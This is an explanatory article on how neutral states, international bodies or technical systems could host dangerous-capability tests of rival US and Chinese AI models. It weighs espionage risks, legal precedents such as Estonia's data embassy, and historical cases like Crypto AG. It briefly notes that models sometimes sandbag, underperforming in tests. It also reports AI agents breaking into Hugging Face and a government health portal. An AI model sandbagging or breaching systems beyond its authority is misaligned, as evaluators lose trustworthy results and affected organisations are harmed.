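# Neutral Hosts and Intermediaries for Testing AI Models Between Rival Powers

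## Why a third party is proposed for testing rival AI models

In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, a neutral host or intermediary is a third party used when one of two rival powers wants assurance about the other's AI model. It may be a neutral state such as Singapore, an international body, or a technical system that both rivals can check. A third party is needed because the rivals' interests conflict. A government that fears a rival's model would like to test it, since a test is better evidence than a promise. But the model's owner has good reason to refuse, because a hostile tester could copy the model or learn how to match it.

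The rivals are chiefly the United States and China, whose companies build most of the "frontier", or most capable, models. Most of the strongest American models are closed, meaning that customers can use them over the internet but cannot download them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), describes China's models as almost all open source, so that anyone can download, modify and run them. An American laboratory can therefore test a published Chinese model at home without asking permission, but a Chinese laboratory cannot do the same with a closed American model. Neither country can examine a model that the other has not yet released or has built for its armed forces. A third party would be useful mainly for these closed and unreleased models.

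### What an evaluation needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if a person misused the model or if it ran out of control. Common subjects include breaking into computer networks and helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The evaluator designs and runs the test, using tasks with checkable outcomes. In a hacking test, the evaluator might build a copy of a company's network on isolated machines, give the model the tools a human attacker would use, tell it to reach a particular file, and count how often it succeeds over many attempts. The evaluator then compares the success rate with a threshold or with human experts' performance.

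A high score is good evidence that a model has the capability being tested, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because better instructions or more attempts might have led to success. Models also sometimes perform below their real ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

Such a test has four ingredients:

- A model, in the right version. Companies usually train the public version to refuse dangerous requests. Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, is a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. An evaluator with access to Fable alone would learn a good deal about the safeguards and much less about what the model underneath could do.
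- Test content, meaning the tasks and their answers. Developers who see the tasks in advance can train a model to pass or to fail them. Tasks about weapons may also contain dangerous knowledge of their own.
- Computing power. The largest models run only on clusters of specialised chips, and whoever operates the machines may be able to see what passes through them.
- Skilled staff, who need to know both the model and the field in question, such as virology or network security. They take what they learn home with them.

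When one power tests its own model, all four ingredients usually come from the same country. In a test between rivals, they may come from different parties, and the proposals for an intermediary differ mainly in who supplies each ingredient and who gets to see it.

### Query access and model weights

A person with query access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs while the model stays on its owner's computers. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights and the code to run them has the model.

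An owner who grants query access can still log every question, limit the number of questions, block some subjects and close the account. If the weights leak, the owner loses that control, and whoever has them can run the model offline, train its safeguards away and pass it on to others. Some evaluations allow more than queries without handing over the weights. For instance, the owner may let the evaluator retrain the model slightly on the owner's machines to see what it could do with preparation.

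Query access is safer for the owner but still carries risk. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies (the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American frontier models over millions of exchanges, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A competitor can train its own model on these outputs and gain some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights. The accusation comes from one side of the rivalry, but the method is well known. An owner could reduce the risk by limiting an evaluator to far fewer queries than the millions alleged.

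Suppose state B wants to know whether a new model in state A can shut down an electricity grid without human help. A could hand over the weights, but then B would have the model. If A instead let B query the model, A would see B's questions and learn something about what B's experts know and fear. B also couldn't be sure that the model answering was the one A intends to use. A could also run the test itself and announce the result, which would protect both sides' secrets but leave B with only A's word. The hope is that an intermediary both sides accept can do part of the work and leave each less exposed.

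### Four jobs for a third party

"Neutral host" may refer to any of four jobs:

- Convening the rivals. The third party offers a place to meet, an agenda and perhaps a chair. It touches no model and no test content.
- Running tests by query. The third party sends tasks to a model that stays with its owner, and reports the result to the rival. The owner has to trust it with the model's outputs. The rival has to trust its skill and honesty, and needs some ground for believing that the owner connected the right model.
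- Holding the weights. The owner delivers a copy of the model, and the third party runs it on its own premises. The owner then finds it harder to meddle with the test while it runs, but depends on somebody else's guards, staff, networks and chips.
- Judging disputes. The third party decides contested points, such as whether a score crossed an agreed threshold or whether the owner changed the model after the test. Both rivals have to be ready to accept a ruling that goes against them.

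These jobs require very different amounts of trust, and partly different kinds. A careless convener may embarrass the two governments without either of them losing a model. If an evaluator with query access proves unreliable, the owner can end the access but cannot undo earlier leaks. A custodian of weights has to protect them every day against well-resourced intelligence services, and a single failure is permanent. A judge may see few secrets or many, depending on the dispute, but unlike the others it can declare a state's model dangerous or clear it. A country with a long record of hosting peace talks has shown that it can convene, but that record is not evidence that it could guard weights.

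### Where the two governments stand

So far the United States and China have talked to each other directly, and about AI risks and methods rather than access to models. An early meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion strayed into politics and trade.

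The talks revived after Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. At a summit in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a best-practices protocol to keep malicious non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He added that he did not think China would be discussing the matter if it were ahead. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue.

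Its first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited President Donald Trump in Washington, and late on 25 September the White House announced that the visit had produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

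Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In an interview a week later, Bessent still described a notification process as something he planned to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He also said that the US government's reviews of new models are voluntary, which means Washington cannot count on having its own test result for every model that might worry Beijing.

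The incident channel would serve a different purpose from an evaluation because it would be used after something had gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. In similar incidents, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo thought that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such events, and that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. The channel would therefore face the same secrecy problem that an intermediary is supposed to ease.

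Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange was to take place when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

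None of the accounts of the Shenzhen talks cited here mentions model testing, so it is unclear whether the exchange that Bessent expected took place. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and the United States had not yet published its account when that article appeared. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. The most definite result came from Bessent, who told CNBC a day after the talks that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump,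 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that understanding, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The presidents' next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

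### Exchanging methods is not testing each other's models

Bessent's sentence describes an exchange of testing methods, which is much less than mutual inspection. If American officials explain how their laboratories test a model for hacking ability, Chinese laboratories can run the same kind of test on Chinese models. But they learn nothing about any particular American model and gain no way to check what an American company reports about one. The exchange could still help prepare for mutual inspection, since two rivals who have never compared methods are unlikely to accept the same test result.

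How far the dialogue should go beyond that is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former US official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo envisions a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both too ambitious. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share test protocols and mitigation measures, with neither side making its conduct depend on the other's. They would leave red lines until the two governments have rebuilt a minimum of trust, and they would keep access to American models off the agenda. For now, political conditions favor their position on access. An intermediary that tests models would need that kind of access, and an international one would also face open hostility in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September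 summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

No third party is publicly known to have tested a closed frontier model from one bloc on behalf of the other. A secret test is conceivable, but the public evidence is against it. When a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic shared the model for defensive work with a group of partners that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

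Governments have since added their own barriers, which could affect a neutral host as well as a rival. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July, when MacCarthy and Schonander wrote, it still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. Under such a rule, an evaluator in a neutral country counts as foreign and would need US permission to query the model. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A host that relies on such chips might therefore also need US permission to test a Chinese model.

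## Who could learn what, with and without an intermediary

An intermediary that tests a model for two rivals must handle things that at least one of them wants to keep secret. Whether espionage becomes harder depends on what the intermediary handles and who can get access to it there. One way to find out is to list the secrets in a test and the parties that might steal them, then check for each secret and party whether the intermediary removes a way to steal it or adds one. This comparison counts only the risks that the intermediary changes. For example, a model owner already depends on a chip supplier that could tamper with its machines, so the intermediary's supplier matters only as an additional risk.

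### The secrets in a test

Both the model's owner and the evaluator have something to hide. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) use P for the information that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R for the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If P and R overlap (P ∩ R ≠ ∅), the two have a privacy problem. If the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to hide, they have a mutual privacy problem. "Information" here includes assurances, such as good evidence that the evaluator has received the right version of the model.

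One side often wants access to something the other wants to withhold. The evaluator often needs a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner has good reason to restrict. The owner may want to read the test code before it runs, which would reveal the tasks. An intermediary can hold the disputed items so that neither rival has to show them to the other, but the party that wanted to keep them must still hand them over.

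Six secrets matter most:

- Model weights.
- Inference code, the software that loads the weights onto chips and produces answers. It can reveal the model's architecture, along with methods that companies use to get better answers by spending more computing power on each question.
- Outputs, which a rival can use to train its own model. Evaluators would also like to see the probability that the model gives to each possible next token, because they then need fewer repeated runs, but an outsider can use those probabilities to infer details of the architecture.
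- The owner's techniques for drawing out capabilities, which researchers call elicitation. These are the instructions, tools and search methods with which the owner's staff get the best performance from the model. An evaluator who lacks them may underrate it.
- The evaluator's test content, which may include knowledge that the evaluator's government regards as secret.
- The result, which can point to a weakness.

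Weights are a file, so a host can at least know where they are. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the American research organisation RAND describes know-how as harder to protect, because it is spread over source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. An owner that sends engineers to a host to help run its model therefore exposes know-how as well as weights.

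A test result can be dangerous even when everything else stays hidden. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) gives the example of a test that checks whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A rival that learned the answer would know something about a possible weakness in the other side's forces without seeing the model or its outputs. The model's owner can guard against this by inspecting the test first, but then it learns which camouflage the rival cares about. A neutral evaluator could inspect the test instead, but it would then know what both sides were worried about.

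### Who might take them

The arrangement is meant to keep the rival out, but the rival can break into the host's systems, recruit one of the host's employees, or draw conclusions from results it receives legitimately.

The host might also steal the model. A neutral state may have its own AI industry, and a copy of a frontier model would be valuable to it or to a government whose favour it wants. An employee might steal the model even if the host government is honest. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of weight theft, discussed human insiders as one way weights could leave a company. After the test, a host can wipe a computer's memory in front of witnesses, but Harack and colleagues point out that it cannot erase what a human assessor remembers.

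A state outside the rivalry may also break in, and a host's copy would be especially attractive to it if it has no frontier model of its own. Finally, the hardware supplier could build a weakness into the chips or network equipment before they arrive. If a Chinese owner's model runs on American-designed chips, the supplier is on the rival's side even when the host is in a third country.

The table compares direct testing with two kinds of mediated testing. It assumes that the host also acts as evaluator and that the rival supplies part of the test content. "Host side" means the host, its staff, its hardware supplier and anyone who breaks in.

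| Secret | Rival queries the owner's model directly | Host queries a model that stays with the owner | Host runs a copy on its own premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody new | Nobody new | Host side |
| Inference code | Nobody new | Nobody new | Host side |
| Outputs | Rival | Host side; the rival sees only what the host passes on | Host side; the rival sees only what the host passes on |
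| Elicitation techniques | Rival, if the owner shares them | Host side, if the owner shares them | Host side, if the owner shares them |
| Test content | Owner, from its logs | Owner, from its logs, and host side | Host side |
| Result | Rival; the owner can often work it out from its logs | Host side first, then whoever the agreement names | Host side first, then whoever the agreement names |

When the host sends queries to the owner's machines, the owner benefits most, because the rival no longer reads the outputs and the weights stay where they are. The rival benefits much less, because the owner still sees every question and now the host does too. To hide the questions from the owner, the host has to run the model itself, which means the owner has to give it the weights, the owner's most valuable secret.

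### Three kinds of trust

When a government says it trusts a host, it may mean that it expects the host to keep secrets, to report true results, or not to block the test or seize the equipment. A host may deserve one of these kinds of trust but not the others.

The table covers whether secrets are kept. Whether the host reports true results is a separate matter, and the two rivals fear opposite errors. The model's owner fears a false alarm that would bring pressure to withdraw a harmless model, while the rival fears that a dangerous model will be cleared. A host that depends on one of them for trade or defence has a motive to err in that government's favour, and could do so without leaking anything.

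The owner can also falsify the result. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it may have a commercial reason to present one version of a model for testing and sell another. A host that holds the weights can run every test on the same copy, but it still needs a way to check that this copy is the model the owner uses.

Harack and colleagues observe that a state can always take a site on its own territory by force, even one guarded by foreigners, as embassies are. Without using force, it can control which people and equipment enter and monitor the signals that leave. A host might also threaten to close the site unless the rivals grant it concessions. Harack and colleagues think that a site used only for verification would give its host little power to do this, and that having sites in several countries would reduce that power further. That seems right as long as the rivals can go elsewhere.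 If the rivals had agreed not to release any model before it passed a test, and only one country could run the test, that country would have considerable leverage because it could delay the release.

Suppose a rival has been querying the owner's model directly, and a neutral state then takes custody of a copy. The rival now has more reason to believe the results, because the owner no longer controls the machine that produces the answers. However, the weights are less certain to stay secret. The power to stop the test also moves from the owner, who could close the rival's account, to the host, who can deny the rival access.

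### The ideal third party and its critics

Cryptographers have long used an imaginary third party as a standard. Every participant sends it a private input, it performs an agreed calculation, and it returns only the agreed output. In *The God Protocols* (1997), Nick Szabo compared it to a deity who is on everybody's side and never gossips. Participants learn nothing about each other's inputs beyond what they could work out from the output and their own input. In a model test, the owner would send in the weights, the rival would send in the tasks, and both would receive only "pass" or "fail".

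Even this ideal would not solve the camouflage problem, because there the damaging secret is the output itself. But it would stop the host, its staff, intruders and suppliers from taking secrets. A real intermediary therefore adds risk to the extent that it falls short of this ideal.

Szabo, a computer scientist who wrote about digital contracts, was interested in replacing a perfectly trusted intermediary with mathematics. In multiparty computation, several participants jointly run a program without seeing one another's inputs. His simplest example is a sale. Alice enters the most she will pay, Bob enters the least he will accept, and the program tells them only whether her figure is higher than his. They learn whether a deal is possible without revealing their limits to each other.

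He acknowledged three limits. The method was very slow, sometimes needing one network message for each arithmetic step. Designers also had to trade off privacy and fairness against the ability to keep running when participants dropped out. And the program would do only what its designers had specified, so it could not replace a human intermediary who contributes knowledge or judgement. This last limit applies to model testing because, although a program can count how many machines a model has broken into, an expert may have to decide whether a new plan for making a pathogen would work.

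Szabo (2001) argued in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* that when the designer of a security system writes "a trusted third party does this", the problem has only moved to an institution that the designer has not designed. His main example was the certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. He had helped build one. The designers of secure web connections had treated reliance on these companies as harmless, but the companies became by far the most expensive part of the system, charging several hundred dollars for a certificate when the security software cost a few dollars per user. Their procedures for checking identities were also much more vulnerable to attack than the cryptography they supported.

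Szabo recommended replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a suggestion he credited to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. "Both governments trust Singapore to hold the model" then becomes "both governments are vulnerable to Singapore", which raises the question of how. A list of the people they are vulnerable to would include Singapore's network administrators and the makers of its chips. Sealed chips may shorten that list, though they have weaknesses of their own. Szabo noted that users of a device that proves which code it is running still have to trust its manufacturer.

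Szabo conceded that no protocol is entirely free of such assumptions, so his argument does not rule intermediaries out. He wanted designers to write down what each third party is and is not expected to do, estimate the cost and risk of each item, and then look for a design that requires less of third parties. Where an attack was unlikely in practice, he preferred to leave a small security hole open rather than create an institution to close it. He also valued established intermediaries such as Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company, but doubted that they could adapt to tasks very different from those they had developed to handle.

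Szabo's argument against trusted third parties has less force between hostile governments than in commerce. He was comparing a third party with a protocol that could do the same job without one. For a closed frontier model, the alternative to an intermediary may be no test at all, or a direct test that exposes the owner more. The security risk an intermediary adds may then be acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of the alternative.

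### A worked example

A short calculation shows when it is. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that, if the rival tests a model directly, a certain secret leaks to it with probability 0.30. If a host runs the test instead, the rival can obtain the secret in two ways. It breaks into the host with probability 0.15, or someone on the host's side hands it the secret with probability 0.05. The secret stays safe only if neither happens:

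- Probability that the secret stays safe: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81
- Probability of a leak through the host: 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.19

The host reduces the risk of a leak from 0.30 to 0.19. If its defences were poorer and the rival broke in with probability 0.30, the probability of a leak would be 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.34, which is higher than without the host. If the other figures stay the same, the host lowers the risk only when the chance of a break-in is below about 0.26.

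The multiplication assumes that the two events are independent, meaning that a break-in makes a handover neither more nor less likely. They may be linked, since a bribed administrator could both pass on files and open the network, but the assumption makes little difference here. If every handover happened alongside a break-in, the first result would be 0.15, and if the two never happened together, it would be 0.20. For the poorly defended host, the range is 0.30 to 0.35, so that host cannot beat direct testing however the two events are linked.

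Independence matters much more when an attacker has to defeat two safeguards in a row. Harack and colleagues give the example of two safeguards that a cheat defeats with probabilities 0.20 and 0.05. If the safeguards are independent, the cheat defeats both with probability 0.01. But if whatever defeats the stronger safeguard always defeats the weaker one, that probability is 0.05, five times as high. Two guards on the same payroll, or two security systems from the same supplier, may therefore protect a host much less than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

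The example counts only leaks to the rival, so it omits the possibility that the host quietly keeps the model for itself. It also assumes that both arrangements put the same secret at risk. If direct testing puts some outputs at risk while the host holds the weights, the owner has to consider how harmful each loss would be. Suppose losing the outputs counts as one unit of harm and losing the weights counts as ten. The expected harm is then 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for the direct test and 0.19 × 10 = 1.9 for the host, so the host is the worse choice even though a leak is less likely.

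The chance of a break-in will also rise if the host attracts more models. An intelligence service has to find a flaw or recruit an insider however many models the building contains, but the reward grows with each one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operation costs 100, succeeds with probability 0.2 and yields a gain of 300 per model. If the host has one model, the expected gain is 0.2 × 300 = 60, which is less than the operation costs. With two models, the expected gain rises to 120, enough to justify the operation. A host that holds models from both blocs is also a target for each bloc and for states outside them, and a single break-in might expose all the models.

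However, several owners can share the cost of guards and secure buildings, so a specialised site may be better defended than any one of them could afford. The earlier RAND study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, and the 2026 study lists 44 ways to steal know-how. These counts do not show how likely each method is to succeed, but a host would still need a defence against every method that a state could carry out.

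### Which kinds of cooperation carry less risk

Two governments may decide that no host is good enough yet and still want to work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), describes four kinds of risk in such work. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other strategic technologies, for instance when a study of AI hacking requires detailed knowledge of a country's networks. Or it could give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, such as by building a backdoor (a hidden means of access) into a shared system.

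The authors then rate four areas of work against these dangers:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
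| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The authors consider verification methods and protocols more suitable than the other two areas, though they don't rule those out. Verification methods check a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, and the partners can limit in advance what the check reveals. The Open Skies Treaty did this for military observation flights by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. One partner might still build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance, so the authors suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

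Evaluations are riskier largely because they can reveal elicitation techniques and test content. Telling a language model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A rival that learns a newer such technique from a joint test can use it to improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous capability also gives anyone trying to develop that capability a way to measure progress. Joint testing may also require privileged access to the model and the machines, although Bucknall and colleagues think it unlikely that a partner could abuse that access completely unnoticed.

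The ratings are the authors' judgements, and each covers a wide range of activities. "Evaluations" includes tests for false or biased statements, which need no state secrets, and tests for help with biological weapons, which might need them. Rivals would want an intermediary mainly for the second kind, so its work would probably carry more risk than the table's average.

The exchange of "best practices" that Bessent described in November could likewise fall into either of two rows. It would count as work on protocols if the two governments agreed on how to report a test result or which incidents to record. If their experts compared the prompts and tools that get the most out of a model in a hacking test, they would reveal elicitation techniques, whether or not a neutral host was present.

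## A neutral state as host

A neutral state that hosts a test supplies a building, the law that applies inside it, electricity and network lines, guards and perhaps some of the staff. Each gives the host government a different way to interfere, and a stronger state could press it to misuse any of them.

| What the host supplies | What it could do with it | What the rivals could do in response |
|---|---|---|
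| Premises | Enter secretly, or hide listening devices in the walls before the rivals arrive | Inspect the building during construction and watch every entrance afterwards |
| Law | Order a search, seize machines as evidence, question staff or close the site | Obtain immunity by treaty |
| Power and network lines | Cut the supply, record traffic, or measure electricity use for clues about the work inside | Bring generators, encrypt the traffic, or run the test without any outside connection |
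| Guards | Let an intruder in, or keep the rivals out | Post their own guards inside the host's |
| Staff | Recruit an employee, or give the job to an intelligence officer | Bring their own staff, or let nobody work alone |

Some of this interference would be obvious. If the host cut the power or locked the doors, both rivals would know within minutes, and other governments would hesitate to use that host again. The host would risk much less by tapping a cable or recruiting an employee, because either might go unnoticed for years. A treaty therefore helps most against open interference, where a breach is easy to prove.

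A well-meaning host may still give way to pressure. The American restrictions on Mythos and Fable in June 2026 caused massive disruption for companies and governments abroad that used the models, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. The restrictions were unrelated to hosting tests, but they showed how much harm a supplier state can do at short notice. A host that needed such models, or the chips to run them, might have to reveal a rival's secrets to keep its supply.

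### Immunity for a room of servers

The closest legal precedent is Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which holds copies of the data the Estonian government would need if an attack destroyed its servers at home. Estonia could have relied on the Vienna Convention of 1961, which protects ordinary embassies, but nobody knew whether a court would apply it to servers. Estonia did not want to be the first to test this, as the Estonian lawyer Laura Kask explained in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, so it negotiated a separate agreement, which the two governments signed on 20 June 2017.

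The text appears, with the Luxembourg government's commentary, in Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi* (2017). Its main terms are:

- No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without approval from Estonia's representative. Officials may presume that approval in a fire or another dangerous emergency that requires immediate action.
- The premises and the data are exempt from search and seizure, and Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process.
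- Estonia may use any encryption it likes, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the site's communications.
- Luxembourg must protect the site against intruders as well as it protects its own. The commentary promises physical security to NATO standards.
- Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative.

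Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, described the arrangement to Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction". According to Luxembourg's commentary, however, the site is not legally an embassy and the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. International and European Union law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law supplements them. Estonia's protection therefore depends on what Luxembourg promised in the agreement.

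Those promises stop courts, creditors and police officers with a warrant. But the agreement gives individuals no privileges or immunities, so Luxembourg's police could still question or arrest a technician who knew the passwords. Engineers who knew how to run the model at an AI testing site would be exposed in the same way unless the treaty protected them too.

Covert access is harder to deal with by treaty. A secret break-in by the host's intelligence service would breach the rule against entry, but the guest would have to discover it. Estonia could then take Luxembourg to arbitration, where each government has two months to appoint its arbitrator. A tribunal might award compensation, but it could not make stolen model weights secret again. The emergency exception would also worry a model owner, since a false fire alarm could give officials a lawful reason to enter.

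Estonia and Luxembourg are allies, and their agreement has only one guest, so a site for two rivals would need additional rules. If the model's owner alone could admit people, the rival might fear that the owner's engineers would replace the model. If both had to approve every visitor, either could delay repairs. The treaty would also have to assign the weights to the owner and the test content to the rival, so that the host returned each to the right party.

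### When the agreement ends

In their July 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues argue that every verification scheme must allow for a party leaving the agreement, even if that seems unlikely. The state where the hardware is located may then take control of it. If a site is in the owner's country, the owner can watch for theft and tampering, but the rival has more reason to fear that someone will steal its tests or manipulate their results. If the site is in the rival's country, the rival can watch over its tests, but the owner has more reason to fear theft and tampering.

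These fears need not be equally strong. An owner who submits a secret military model to a fairly generic test has more to lose than the rival who supplies the test. If the tests are also secret and expensive to develop, both sides have a lot at stake. Harack and colleagues think a neutral state may be one of the best locations overall, and they expect the choice of location to be a key part of any negotiation.

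One proposal separates the choice of host country from control of the test site. Ideally, the host would not be strongly aligned with either rival, and the rivals would jointly control the site, so that nothing entered or left unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data, without asking the other.

That right matters because no treaty can stop soldiers from seizing a building. The owner would lose little by wiping the machines, since it would still have the original model at home, but the rival would lose an unfinished test. An owner who expected a bad result could therefore use a supposed intrusion as an excuse to wipe them. The agreement could discourage this by requiring the owner to deliver a new copy within a few days. But wiping helps only if someone notices the intrusion in time, so it offers little protection against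 a host that secretly copies the data.

Harack and colleagues also see an advantage in the risk of seizure. If states placed a large part of their computing power in neutral territory, each would have a reason to stay in the agreement, because a state that broke it could lose access to that computing power. A small site used only for tests would provide little of this incentive. Harack and colleagues believe that states could start building a neutral data centre at once, but warn that it would face security problems for which nobody has published a robust solution.

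### Crypto AG

Intelligence services have used a neutral country's reputation as cover before. Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, sold encryption machines to governments around the world. The official Swiss account of its history is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) by the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services.

American intelligence first used Crypto AG with the consent of its Swedish owner. In 1970, American services and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly became joint owners of the company. It exported machines with deliberately weak encryption, which the services could break with realistic effort. Much of this early history comes from an internal American account that journalists obtained. The GPDel considered the document authentic but found its passages on Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes wrong.

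In 1992 Iran arrested a representative of the company and held him for several months. The BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*. The BND left the partnership in 1993, while the CIA stayed until the company's liquidation in 2018.

The Swiss foreign intelligence service learned in autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting weak machines. It began collecting technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too, and later did so with American consent. In 1994 and 1995 the Swiss federal police tried to find out who owned the company, but had to give up without an answer. During that investigation, the intelligence service withheld what it knew from the country's political leaders. No defence minister before the one in office in 2020 learned of the operation.

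The GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto AG's actions, but that the cooperation had been legal. Swiss law allowed the country's intelligence service and a foreign one to use a Swiss company together to gather information about other states, and still did when the delegation reported in 2020. The delegation also observed that Swiss companies benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign services a reason to use them as cover.

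Crypto AG was a supplier, and the Swiss government had made no promise to its customers. A host that had signed a treaty and admitted inspectors from both rivals would find it harder to deceive them. But the ministers' ignorance suggests that even such a host's government could give a guarantee in good faith while its own intelligence service was breaking it.

The company also failed to win over the West's main adversaries, despite being based in a neutral country. According to DW, neither the Soviet Union nor China bought its machines. A host for AI tests would have to convince customers like these.

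The Swiss government bought the machines too, but probably came to no harm. The GPDel assumed that Crypto AG had never supplied weak ones to the Swiss authorities, who could check the security of what they bought and influence its design. It added that they could do this only with suppliers that developed and made their products in Switzerland. A host for frontier models would probably have to buy American- or Chinese-designed chips, so it could not protect itself in the same way.

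### Neutrals chosen by each side

Rivals who cannot agree on one neutral party can each choose their own. The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission on this principle. Its inspection teams checked at named ports of entry that neither side was building up its forces, and could also investigate reported violations elsewhere.

The United Nations Command, led by the United States, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. The North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice text, quoted in Gabriel Jonsson's study of the commission, counted a nation as neutral if its combat forces had not taken part in the war, so two members of the Soviet bloc could qualify. Their independence is open to doubt. Tomáš Smetánka's chapter on the Czechoslovak delegation's first year, in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search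 for Peace* (Pajas, Moon and colleagues), is titled "Under Chinese Command".

Choosing members this way made the commission easier to accept but made agreement difficult. With two nominees from each side, a majority of three needs the vote of at least one of the accused side's nominees. If the United States and China each named a state to evaluate a model, the two states could reach incompatible results.

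The commission soon lost most of its inspection work. By December 1955 Sweden and Switzerland had proposed reorganising it. The Soviet ambassador Ivanov (1955) recorded that Poland supported them, but that North Korea's foreign minister, Nam Il, was unsure of their motives. In May 1956 the United States told its wartime allies that they should soon take steps to abolish the commission. By then only three inspection teams remained on each side, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Korean Truce Supervision*.

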